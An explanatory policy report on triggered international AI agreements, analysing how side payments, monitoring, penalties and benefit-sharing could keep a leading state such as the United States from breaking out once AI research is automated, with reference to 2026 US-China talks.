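# Side payments and benefit-sharing to keep a leading AI state inside a triggered agreement

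## What is a triggered agreement, and why might the leading state leave it?

In a triggered agreement on artificial intelligence (AI), states agree in advance to limits that take effect only when AI development reaches a stated milestone. Until then, they may build what they like, subject to any reporting or inspection they have accepted. Afterward, each state must restrict its development, for instance by capping the size of new models or halting some lines of research. A natural milestone is the automation of AI research, when AI systems do most of the work of making better AI systems.

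AI research runs in a loop in which people propose a change to a model or to how it learns, write the code, train a version on specialised chips, measure the result and decide what to try next. AI systems can take over parts of this loop, such as the coding, while people still choose the direction. Full automation means that AI systems do most of the loop, including choosing the experiments. Each improved system can then help develop the next, which can shorten the time between improvements.

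Suppose one state reaches the milestone twelve months before its nearest rival, and its research then runs at three times the old pace. By the time the rival reaches it, the first state has made what used to be three years of progress, so its one-year lead has grown to three. The factor of three is only illustrative, and the real figure could be much smaller because experiments need chips, which adding AI researchers does not provide. But a government that believes in even a modest speed-up will see the milestone as the worst time to stop.

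### Why sign early and bind later

Restraint requires little sacrifice before the milestone, so a government that doubts the milestone will come gives up little by signing. Tests and inspections take years to build, and signing early gives officials a reason to start on them. States also cannot be sure early on which of them will lead, so each has some interest in a rule that would protect it if it ended up behind.

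A triggered agreement resembles an existing kind of treaty, the framework convention. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals since 2023, describes framework conventions as treaties in which states first accept loosely worded duties and later spell them out in protocols. The United Nations climate convention of 1994 works this way. A new protocol normally needs fresh consent from each state, whereas the limits in a triggered agreement come into force without another round of signatures. States therefore have one fewer chance to block the limits, but they can still disobey them, and by then every state knows who is ahead.

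### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose one such agreement, a conditional AI safety treaty triggered by the amount of computation used to train a model. Any developer that exceeds a set amount would have to submit to audits of the model and of the developer's information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in Britain, Japan and several other countries, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

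Under this treaty, therefore, crossing the threshold leads to an inspection, and a pause follows only if the inspection finds a problem. The trigger also applies to a particular model, while a trigger tied to automated research would bind every developer at once. The two designs still overlap, because the ability to do AI development is on the lists of dangerous capabilities that such audits might test for.

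Computation is an attractive trigger because it is easy to count. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. Governments can also watch the concentrated supply chain for the chips that perform them, and models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed disagree widely about the threshold. Miotti and Wasil would set it at 10²¹ FLOP, Bilge at 10²³, Trager and others at 10²⁴ and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold spread. Some proposals add further thresholds, such as Bilge's, which would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit any above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

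A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, which is why Miotti and Wasil want states to review the figure at least once a year, and why Heim and Koessler argue for revisions every couple of months. Automated research would speed this up by producing better algorithms, so a threshold in FLOP could become outdated fastest when states most needed it. People also disagree about whether to count only the computation in a model's main training run or also the computation used to refine and run the model afterwards. AI systems that do research would use a great deal of this later computation.

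Drafters could instead base the trigger on what AI systems can do. This is closer to what governments worry about, but researchers describe the tests it would rely on as immature, and small changes in a test's wording can shift the score. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, points out that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes may still be unable to do the dangerous thing in practice. A leading state could use that argument to deny that the trigger had fired. Miotti and Wasil would require developers to show that their systems are safe, though they concede that nobody can yet fully explain how a system reaches its conclusions.

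The most thorough tests require access to a model's inner workings and staff with security clearance. According to the review, a safety institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country, so other states would have to accept its results. If states disputed whether the milestone had been reached, the leader's own officials would hold most of the evidence.

### The leader's choice

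The leading state, or leader, is the state whose AI developers are furthest ahead when the trigger fires. It can then comply and hold its developers to the limits. It can break out, which means resuming the forbidden development, openly or in secret, while the others still comply. Or it can abandon the agreement and race openly, which frees the others to race too.

In an open race, the laggards, the states behind the leader that could still compete, develop AI as fast as they can, and the pressure tempts every side to skimp on safety. During a breakout, the laggards' programmes stay paused, at least until they notice. The response window is the time in which they can still respond before the breakout succeeds, for example by restarting their own programmes or imposing sanctions. A leader has more to gain from breaking out if it expects the window to be short or expects to stay hidden through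 most of it.

Under the participation condition, a state joins only if the agreement is worth more to it than having no agreement, which here usually means an open race. Under the compliance condition, a state that has joined obeys only if obeying is worth more to it than breakout. A leader can meet the first condition and fail the second, because its government may prefer a shared halt to a reckless race but prefer even more that only its rivals halt.

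The conditions diverge further over time. A state may have signed because it thought it had an even chance of being the laggard and wanted the protection. If it finds at the trigger that it is the leader, that protection now benefits another state, and it has less reason to stay even though it signed in good faith. Since most treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice, the leader may also reconsider whether to participate, with better information than it had when it signed.

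The leader may still choose to stay. In a breakout, it could lose control of what it builds, which would endanger the leader as well as other states. Other states may also retaliate, and the leader may value its standing in other treaties. If its government takes the risks of automated research seriously enough, complying is already the better choice, even without payment. The case for payments applies when the leader finds leaving nearly as attractive as staying, or when its government underrates the danger.

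### What the payments are, and who pays

A side payment is anything of value, such as money or a tariff concession, that a state receives in return for joining or obeying an agreement. A side payment to the leader is meant to make obeying worth as much to it as breakout. A lump sum paid at signature can persuade a state to join, but it gives the state no further reason to obey once it has the money.

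Benefit-sharing means giving other states part of AI's gains without much changing the balance of power, such as a share of revenue or cheap use of a medical system that runs on the leader's own servers. Power-sharing means giving other states technology or decision rights that do change that balance, such as advanced chips, a copy of a frontier model, or a vote on what a joint laboratory builds next. The distinction is not sharp, because a model that speeds up drug research in a laggard's hospitals may also speed up weapons research in its military laboratories.

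Laggards can pay the leader to compensate it for the advantage it gives up, or the leader can pay the laggards not to race. The second arrangement keeps the leader in only indirectly, by giving it less reason to fear that a rival will overtake it while its own developers are held back. A leader that has no such fear and has a good chance of a successful breakout could get everything the arrangement offers more cheaply by leaving.

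Some existing proposals include incentives. According to the review by Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas suggest market access and benefit-sharing to encourage states to take part in a framework convention, and Trager and others would have certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Both ideas mainly affect a state's decision to join. Bilge's proposed joint laboratory is closer to power-sharing, because it would move the most advanced work out of national control.

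### Where matters stand in late 2026

No triggered agreement on AI exists. The United States and China, whose signatures would matter most, have begun to talk about AI, but the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

Washington's public case against slowing down is based on its lead in AI. After that summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said that "they" wanted to stop the country's progress because it was so far ahead. He also ruled out sharing, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In November he was more open to "reasonable" rules, provided they did not destroy trillions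 of dollars of value. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for the Epoch Times, quotes that remark along with a blunter one, "whoever wins SI wins", using the administration's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories must stay ahead because they are the best protection against Chinese models that attackers use in cyber operations, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

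Payment would address some of these reasons better than others. Other states could in principle make up some of the lost commercial value. Inspections, or matching limits on Chinese developers, might ease the fear of Chinese cyberattacks. The belief that the winner takes everything is the hardest to address, because a government that holds it has little reason to accept a share of the benefits.

Beijing's official language is milder. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is not an offer to pause, and a lagging state has its own reason to distrust a pause, because a freeze at the trigger would preserve the ranking at that moment. Beijing could easily see a call to slow down as a bid for permanent American dominance,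 especially since Washington says openly that it intends to stay ahead. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry, in a separate dispute over business regulations, has accused Washington of double standards and pointed to years of American export controls.

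The dialogue between the two governments grew out of trade talks. They held a first session on AI in September as part of their regular economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit later that month, they agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, open a communication channel for AI incidents and hold the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The two governments differ even on the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes. The setting could matter for side payments because officials in the same consultations already bargain over tariffs, but neither government has announced any link between tariff concessions and limits on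 AI.

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Public statements about the incident channel left out who would staff it and what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

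The summit on 19 November produced two announcements. Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though he had earlier insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but that this would not affect the competition for supremacy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding appears in none of the written statements from the talks.

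The separate round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place or, if it did, what it produced. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

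## When would a payment make compliance worth more than breaking out?

A payment can keep a state in a triggered agreement only if it makes up the difference between what the state gets by complying and what it expects to get by breaking out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for that difference. The paper models two rival countries that pause AI development when the leader's AI automates machine-learning engineering, a milestone close to automated research. At that point, the laggard is six months behind.

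### Four outcomes and their values

Each country either pauses or advances. If both pause, they cooperate, and if both advance, they race. If only one advances, it gets the breakout payoff and the other gets the payoff from waiting.

Survival without any control over AI is worth Y to a country, and full strategic control adds Z. The country gets a share χ of that control whether the two countries cooperate or race. Active development reduces its payoff by c, and pausing reduces it by d. A catastrophe destroys both Y and Z, and its probability is p₀ if neither country advances, p₁ if one does and p₂ if both do.

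| Outcome for a country | Formula | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| Breakout that the rival does not answer | (1 − p₁)(Y + Z) − c | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Race | (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| Waiting while the rival advances | (1 − p₁)Y − d | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

The baseline sets Y at 1, Z at 4 and each country's share of control at one half, with catastrophe probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40%. Gan concedes that no evidence guides the choice of Y and Z. The results are therefore useful for seeing the direction of a payment's effect, but much less useful for judging how large a real payment should be.

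Without inspections, the two countries face a prisoners' dilemma. Each does better by advancing, because it gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused.

### Monitoring and the shrinking window

In the game, both countries can pay for monitoring. Its intensity, m, is the average number of findings per month that it would produce against a secret programme, and it costs each country 27m. If a finding arrives within the response window, the other country restarts its own programme and the breakout becomes a race worth only 1.0. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so a country obeys if

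cooperation ≥ e^(−mw) × breakout + (1 − e^(−mw)) × race.

With a 12-month window, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make breaking out worth no more than complying. A country that tries to break out then has a 68% chance of getting 3.2 and a 32% chance of getting 1.0, for an average of 2.5, the same as it would get by complying. Monitoring at this level costs each country 0.86, but cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so both countries would still gain by joining. A country that broke out despite this monitoring would succeed about two times in three.

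The window shrinks as the pause goes on. The gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same, but both keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months. A laggard that starts a secret programme in month 24 has sixteen times the computing power it had when the pause began. In the model, research capacity grows only with the square root of computing power, so the laggard's has quadrupled. The laggard would overtake the frozen leader in 5.7 months instead of 12.

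A shorter window requires more intense monitoring for the same chance of detection. In month 18.9, the window falls below 6.9 months, and that monitoring begins to cost more than the 1.5 each country gains from cooperation. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. For comparison, the paper's running example, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, calls for a five-year pause.

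The calculation counts a laggard's breakout as successful once the laggard overtakes the paused leader. Yet in the same simulation, a leader that waits for the scheduled end of a 36-month pause is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laggard would be tempted to break out only if it could use a temporary lead, for instance in a military confrontation.

### If the agreement preserves the leader's advantage

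A leader would probably expect more than half of the control in a race. In one variant, Gan gives the leader 60% of the control and the laggard 40%, whether they race or keep to the agreement. Complying is then worth 2.86 to the leader and 2.14 to the laggard, while a race is worth 1.24 to the leader and 0.76 to the laggard. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2 to either.

The laggard now has the stronger incentive to break out, because it has more to gain from success and less to lose if inspectors catch it. Cooperation lasts only until month 2.9. To prolong the agreement, the leader therefore has to pay the laggard.

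Gan's paper contains no side payments. Suppose the leader pays the laggard a fixed amount, but only while both comply. The payment lowers the leader's value from obeying, raises the laggard's by the same amount and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. The results below are new calculations made by putting these values into the paper's conditions, not findings of the paper.

| Payment to the laggard | Leader's value from obeying | Laggard's value from obeying | Window needed to deter the leader | Window needed to deter the laggard | Cooperation lasts until |
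|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 2.14 | 3.7 months | 11.2 months | month 2.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.66 | 2.34 | 6.1 months | 8.3 months | about month 13 |
| 0.4 | 2.46 | 2.54 | 10.5 months | 7.0 months | about month 18.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.36 | 2.64 | 13.5 months | 6.3 months | it cannot start |

A payment of 0.4, a tenth of the value of full control, extends the agreement by more than fifteen months. A smaller payment initially leaves the leader better off than no payment. At the start of the pause, the leader keeps 1.58 after monitoring costs if it pays nothing and 1.68 if it pays 0.2. The payment makes the laggard less tempted to break out, so the leader needs to monitor it less.

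At a payment of 0.5, the leader itself defects. Deterring it would require the laggard to have 13.5 months to respond, but in the model it has only 12. The most the leader can pay without defecting is about 0.45, which would keep the agreement going until about month 20.

These results depend on the 12-month window for answering a leader's breakout, which Gan assumes rather than derives. The leader also installs more chips during a pause, so its own secret programme should get faster too. In a variant of the model that allows for this, a leader's breakout becomes decisive once it has made as much progress as a full-speed programme would make in 12 months if it began at the start of the pause. A payment of 0.4 would then extend cooperation only from month 2.9 to about month 3, because paying that much would weaken the leader's own reason to stay. The best payment would be about 0.22, and the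 agreement would last until month 13 or 14.

The source of the laggard's progress also matters. In the baseline, 81% of its initial progress comes from diffusion, or picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion slows as the laggard catches up, which gives the leader more time before it is overtaken. A laggard that kept pace through its own research alone would overtake a frozen leader in six months, too soon for an agreement to start even with equal shares of control. A payment of about 0.2 from the leader would let such an agreement start, but it would last only two or three months.

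Safety research can create value for both countries, whereas a payment only moves value from one to the other. Gan shows that if the laggard matched the leader's safety research during the pause, the risk of catastrophe under cooperation might fall from 10% to 6.8%. Complying would then be worth 2.6 to each country in the equal-share baseline, and cooperation would last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. A leader might therefore gain more from helping the laggard with safety research than from paying it the same amount in cash, provided the help did not also speed up the laggard's other work.

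### If the agreement takes that advantage away

Some agreements would go beyond freezing the countries' ranking and divide control between them. A joint laboratory, for example, could give each country an equal share. A leader that expected to get 80% of the control by racing would give up 30 percentage points by accepting half.

Obeying is then worth 2.5 to each country. A race is worth 1.72 to the leader and 0.28 to the laggard, which would do better to wait and get 0.6. In Gan's baseline, a country gains from restarting after a rival's breakout only if it expects more than a third of the control in a race. This laggard expects a fifth, so its threat to restart is not credible.

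Monitoring cannot deter the leader in this situation. Even if inspectors expose its breakout, the laggard stays paused and the leader still gets 3.2. Without an agreement, the leader also races unopposed and gets 3.2. It therefore needs an extra 0.7 to obey. To join in the first place, it needs 0.7 plus its monitoring costs, since it would have no inspections to pay for outside the agreement. (The paper's own formula for cooperation does not apply, because it assumes that each country would rather race than wait. The figures here come directly from the four payoffs.)

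The laggard gets 2.5 from cooperation and 0.6 without it, so it could offer up to 1.9, less its own monitoring costs. Together, the two countries get 5.0 with the agreement and 3.8 without it. The difference of 1.2 has to cover both countries' monitoring costs, so neither country's costs can exceed 0.6.

At baseline prices, if each country spends 0.6 on monitoring, they have only a 23% chance of catching a breakout by the laggard within 12 months. At that point the laggard is paying the leader 1.3, so complying is worth only 1.2 to it before subtracting its own monitoring costs. Breaking out would be worth 3.2 to the laggard if inspectors missed it and 0.28 if they caught it. Deterring it would require a 68% chance of detection, which costs more than four times what the two countries can afford. No payment satisfies both sides unless monitoring costs less than about a quarter of the baseline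 price.

The payment fails because it comes out of the laggard's reward for obeying. Each unit paid to secure the leader's compliance makes the laggard more likely to break out. States outside the race could avoid this by paying the leader themselves. Obeying would still be worth 2.5 to the laggard, and a 24% chance of detection would deter it from breaking out at the start of the pause. At the baseline price of monitoring, a payment of about 1.3 would be enough to keep the leader in compliance. The outside states would have a reason to contribute, because in the model cooperation halves the risk of catastrophe compared with a leader racing alone.

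The equal split of control also accounts for most of the payment the leader would demand, so a government that wants an equal share has to pay the leader to participate. If the agreement left the leader with 80% of the control, obeying would be worth 3.58 to it, more than an unopposed race. It would then need no payment as long as monitoring reduced its payoff by less than 0.38. But the laggard would get 1.42 from obeying and would need close monitoring.

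Extreme danger can also make a threat to restart less credible. The baseline probability of catastrophe in a race is 40%, but the scenario from which Gan takes the speed of AI progress implies 80%. At that level, the leader, too, would rather wait than respond to a laggard's breakout. After 6.1 months, safety research done during the pause lowers the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible again, but cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a laggard caught breaking out would lose only any payment it was receiving.

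All these calculations assume that a payment stops as soon as the recipient breaks out, even if nobody notices. In practice, a state with a secret programme might keep collecting payments until inspectors caught it. The leader's payment of 0.4 to a laggard with a 40% share would then keep the agreement going only until about month 6, not month 18.5. With the same monitoring, outside states would have to pay a leader that expects 80% about 2.9 to comply, instead of 1.3. The schedule for releasing payments or holding them in escrow therefore matters as much as their size.

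### Payment compared with penalty

Once a state has joined, either a payment for complying or a penalty for breaking out can make compliance the better option, but only the payment makes joining more attractive.

Adding a penalty of 0.5 for any country that inspectors catch breaking out to the baseline with equal shares lowers the value of a discovered breakout from 1.0 to 0.5. Cooperation then lasts until about month 25.7 instead of 18.9. But each country still gains 1.5 by joining the agreement, so neither will spend more on monitoring.

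If an outside party pays each country 0.5 for complying, the value of complying rises to 3.0, the temptation to break out falls, and both countries are willing to spend more on inspections. The window needed for deterrence drops to 1.3 months, compared with 5.4 months with the penalty.

The penalty costs much less than a payment for whoever offers it, because a penalty that deters never has to be imposed, while a payment continues for as long as the agreement does. But a leader that can get 3.2 by staying outside has no reason to fear penalties for breaking an agreement it never signed. Other states could extend the penalties to non-members, for example by restricting their trade. This would pressure the leader to join by making it worse to stay outside, and a powerful leader could retaliate.

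Penalties also can't easily make up for weak monitoring. When the agreement splits control equally but the leader expects 80% in a race, the two countries can achieve at most a 23% chance of catching the laggard cheating. Deterring it at those odds would take a penalty of about 5.6, which is more than the value of 5 that the model assigns to surviving with full control of AI.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a similar limit on collateral that a developer posts before deploying a powerful system and forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To make a developer weigh the full danger, the collateral has to equal twice the loss that a catastrophe would cause each side. Tan acknowledges that no company or state could post that much when the catastrophe is global ruin. Smaller sums would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

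Penalties can also do harm when nobody is sure which projects are dangerous. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) simulates a race in which developers copy whichever strategy earns more. Safe developers can give up some speed to slow down unsafe ones or speed up other safe ones. Strong punishment made safe development prevail where it was better for society but would otherwise have lost out. It could also suppress fast development that would have been worth the risk. Han and colleagues did not find this problem with rewards. Their players are companies in a market, though, and none has the option of staying outside a treaty.

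### Making second place worth more

Benefit-sharing can also make racing less attractive by improving the loser's position. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) represents the gap between winner and loser as the winner's advantage, W. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. States that race accept a 15% chance that their victory ends in catastrophe, while states that pause give up speed for safety. The harm from a catastrophe, C, is measured relative to the value of a safe win.

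A laggard facing a leader that pauses will pause too if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

Here s is the 85% chance that a racing winner stays safe, and P is the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. B measures how much a state improves its odds by racing while its rival pauses. The leader's condition is the same, except that the laggard's chance of winning replaces P. In both conditions, a lower W reduces the cost at which a state starts to prefer a pause.

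Suppose the leader has a 73% chance of winning and B is 1.5, the value in the model's low-uncertainty case. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), then under the formula a laggard should pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 2.8 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the loser keeps 30% (W = 0.7), that threshold falls to 1.65. So if both governments consider a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good, a race is the only stable outcome when the winner takes everything, but a mutual pause becomes stable when the loser keeps 30%.

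Even then, a mutual pause is not guaranteed. Each state will still race if it expects the other to, because the cost at which it would pause alone is much higher (2.7 for the leader and 9.1 for the laggard at W = 0.7). Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". In another situation, "Subversion", the leader pauses for fear of a catastrophe while the laggard races to overtake it. The laggard is then the one that needs persuading, as in the variant of Gan's model with unequal shares.

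Lowering W only approximates a payment for compliance, because in this model the loser gets its larger share whether it paused or raced, and the winner gives up nothing to provide it. A real transfer would come out of the winner's prize, so a leader confident of winning would expect to lose by it. The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

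Tan makes a stronger case for sharing the prize. Suppose a race is already under way and one side is certain to deploy its system soon. If that system fails, both sides suffer the same loss, no matter which of them deployed it. The risk of catastrophe therefore cancels out when a state compares going first with letting the other side go first, and only the prize affects its choice. Sharing the prize more evenly slows the race, whereas greater fear of catastrophe does not.

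The share that the loser would need is

(1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D],

where π is the probability that the system is safe, D is each side's loss in a catastrophe and I is the cost of deployment. If deployment costs 1 and the expected loss from a catastrophe is 2, the loser needs 40% of the prize. As the expected loss grows, the share approaches half.

This cancellation assumes that holding back does not reduce the danger. In the models of Gan and of Roussel and colleagues, a mutual pause does reduce it, so fear of a catastrophe still affects the choice to comply. Tan's model also assumes two identical sides with equal chances of coming first, so on average neither loses anything by promising to share the prize. Once the trigger has fired and everyone knows who leads, making the same promise would mean the leader giving up nearly half of what it expects to win. The sharing rule, like the limits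 themselves, is therefore easier to agree on before the trigger fires.

The same paper warns against relying on inspections alone. While both sides are far from the finish, reliable monitoring reduces the pressure to rush, because each can see that the other is not about to win. Near the finish, monitoring can show the trailing side that it is about to lose, and that side may then rush out an unsafe system. A guaranteed share of the winner's gains would give the trailing side a reason to wait.

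### When restraint needs no payment

In some conditions, the leader holds back out of self-interest. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change the speed of their AI development at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, g, below the companies' top speed of 1. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

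The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing exactly as unattractive as it is in the model. Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot hold development to the pace of safety indefinitely, because either would gain by racing. Above (1 − g)α, endless racing by both companies is unstable, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while. Between these values, racing and restraint are both stable.

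In one example, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between the two limits of 0.5 and 1.0. Per unit of initial profit, two companies that start level get 0.40 each from restraint and about 0.345 each from racing, so neither needs a payment to prefer restraint. But a company with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing at once. The leader lacks confidence that its rival will also slow down after catching up. Inspections could provide that confidence and cost less than a payment.

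When the hazard is low, payments between the two states would not help either. If they start level, both gain more from racing than from restraint, so restraint leaves them with less to divide, and only an outside payer could make up the difference.

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a leader that restrains itself without payment loses its lead. It slows or stops while the follower develops at full speed, and both keep pace with safety only once the follower has caught up. A leader whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety knowledge does not stop. A government that values its lead as much as Washington says it does might refuse these terms or ask for compensation, as the leader would in the earlier example of an equal split.

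Secrecy makes restraint even harder to sustain, because a company that can hide its progress for a time can build a lead before its rival responds. When the risk of disaster is high, restraint survives no matter how long progress stays hidden. At intermediate risk it survives only if that delay is short enough, and at low risk it fails even with a short delay. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but the players in their model care only about profit. A state that also cared about the other harm a disaster would do should find restraint easier.

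### Why binding offers can still fail

Even if some payment would leave both states better off, they may not reach it by making each other offers. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study players who, before choosing their actions, can make binding promises to pay one another depending on what everyone does. They prove that two players can still end up with an inefficient outcome, even when contracts cost nothing to write and both players know all the payoffs.

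However, players can use payments to steer each other toward outcomes that suit themselves. One player can cancel the other's offer by promising to pay the same amount back, and then add an offer of its own. So neither will settle for less than it could get if it alone could make offers.

In the equal-share baseline of Gan's model, without monitoring, side payments can rule out a mutual pause. The leader could offer the laggard slightly more than 0.4 to stay paused while the leader advances. The laggard would accept, because it would get a little over 1.0 instead of the 1.0 from a race. The leader would keep almost 2.8, more than the 2.5 it would get from a mutual pause. The laggard could make the same offer to the leader, so each country would hold out for about 2.8. That adds up to 5.6, but a mutual pause produces only 5.0, so no pair of fixed offers can support it.

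A treaty can avoid this contest by combining the limits, the monitoring and the payment in a package that each state must accept or refuse as a whole. But once the pause has begun, a separate deal becomes tempting again. If inspectors caught the leader breaking out, the leader could still offer the laggard a little over 0.4 not to restart its programme. If the laggard took the money, the leader would get 3.2 from an undiscovered breakout and almost 2.8 from a discovered one. Both are more than the 2.5 it would get from obeying, so no amount of monitoring would deter it.

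## What could other states offer the leader, and would it reward racing?

The United States currently leads, and China is the state most likely to overtake it. China could offer money, trade, raw materials or restraint in other disputes. But several of the things American AI companies most need come from countries outside the race, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, so a serious offer would probably have to involve those countries. To keep the leader in the agreement, an offer must improve on what the leader already gets without an agreement, and other states must be able to withdraw it after a breach.

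### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from roughly $410 billion in 2025. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware) reported the 2026 total after the companies' first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans.

The largest transfers between states are much smaller. Official aid from the OECD's donor countries came to about $212 billion in 2024, by the organisation's preliminary count, and has fallen since. In 2025, Japan promised to put $550 billion into the United States by January 2029, or around $160 billion a year, in return for lower tariffs. Governments can evidently promise large sums for a bargain with Washington, but most of the Japanese money is loans and guarantees. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has committed $165 billion to factories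 in Arizona, the largest foreign direct investment in American history, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*. That money isn't a gift either, because TSMC will own the factories.

Other states would need to replace only the returns the companies lost, not match their spending. If the agreement limited only new models, the companies could still earn money from their existing models and data centres. If the limits instead wiped out the whole return on the roughly $1.1 trillion spent in 2025 and 2026, and investors had expected 10% a year, replacing it would cost about $114 billion a year, more than half of all official aid. Replacing a quarter of that return would cost about $28 billion a year, which a group of rich states could afford. Neither figure covers the larger profits that some investors hope for, or the military value of the lead.

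Beijing could afford sums of this size. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that the Chinese government spent $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, or about $90 billion a year. But Beijing would be paying American companies that it regards as tools of American dominance, and few American politicians would want to depend on Chinese money.

Money is at least easy to stop. If other states pay every quarter, a leader that breaks out of the agreement can keep at most what it received before they noticed. But the leader can't be sure the payments will continue, because parliaments have to approve them repeatedly and a new government may refuse.

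### Access to markets

Governments decide which foreign companies may sell to their citizens and ministries. American AI companies already have most of this business. In August 2025, American models drew 93% of visits to the websites of major American and Chinese language models, according to RAND research cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Other states therefore have little new access to offer, but they could withdraw much of the access American companies already have. Users can also switch quickly. China's share rose by ten percentage points to 13% within two months of the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, then settled at about 6%. These figures count website visits, which are a poor guide to revenue.

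A state that closed its market would hurt itself, because its companies run on American software and cloud services. France announced in early 2026 that government bodies would phase out some Microsoft products in favour of domestic ones. Such changes take time, so threatening them might not worry a leader that expected its breakout to succeed within months.

China could offer something more valuable by buying American AI chips on a large scale, which would enrich American chipmakers. But Washington restricts those sales because the chips would help China catch up. An executive at a Chinese cloud company called the effect of supplying them "huge, really huge", according to *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI developer Anthropic.

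### Minerals and chip-making inputs

Several states control a stage of the supply chain that the leader can't quickly replace. The positions below come from the Council on Foreign Relations.

| State | What it supplies | Obstacle to cutting off the leader |
|---|---|---|
| China | Most of the world's mined and processed rare earths | It needs advanced chips from American companies |
| Taiwan | The vast majority of the most advanced chips, made by TSMC | It relies on American support against China |
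| Netherlands | All extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, made by ASML | Machines already delivered stay in the customer's factory |
| Japan | About 90% of two materials used in chip-making, including the light-sensitive coatings that pattern circuits | It is an American ally |
| Qatar | Helium for cooling and chip manufacturing | Its exports depend on the Strait of Hormuz, which the 2026 Iran war disrupted |

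These suppliers could do more to punish a breach than to reward compliance, since the leader already buys what they sell. To reward compliance, they would have to promise something extra, such as long contracts at fixed prices or an end to export licence requirements. Beijing already uses its licence requirements for rare earths as leverage, so it could offer to lift them, then reimpose them if the leader breached the agreement.

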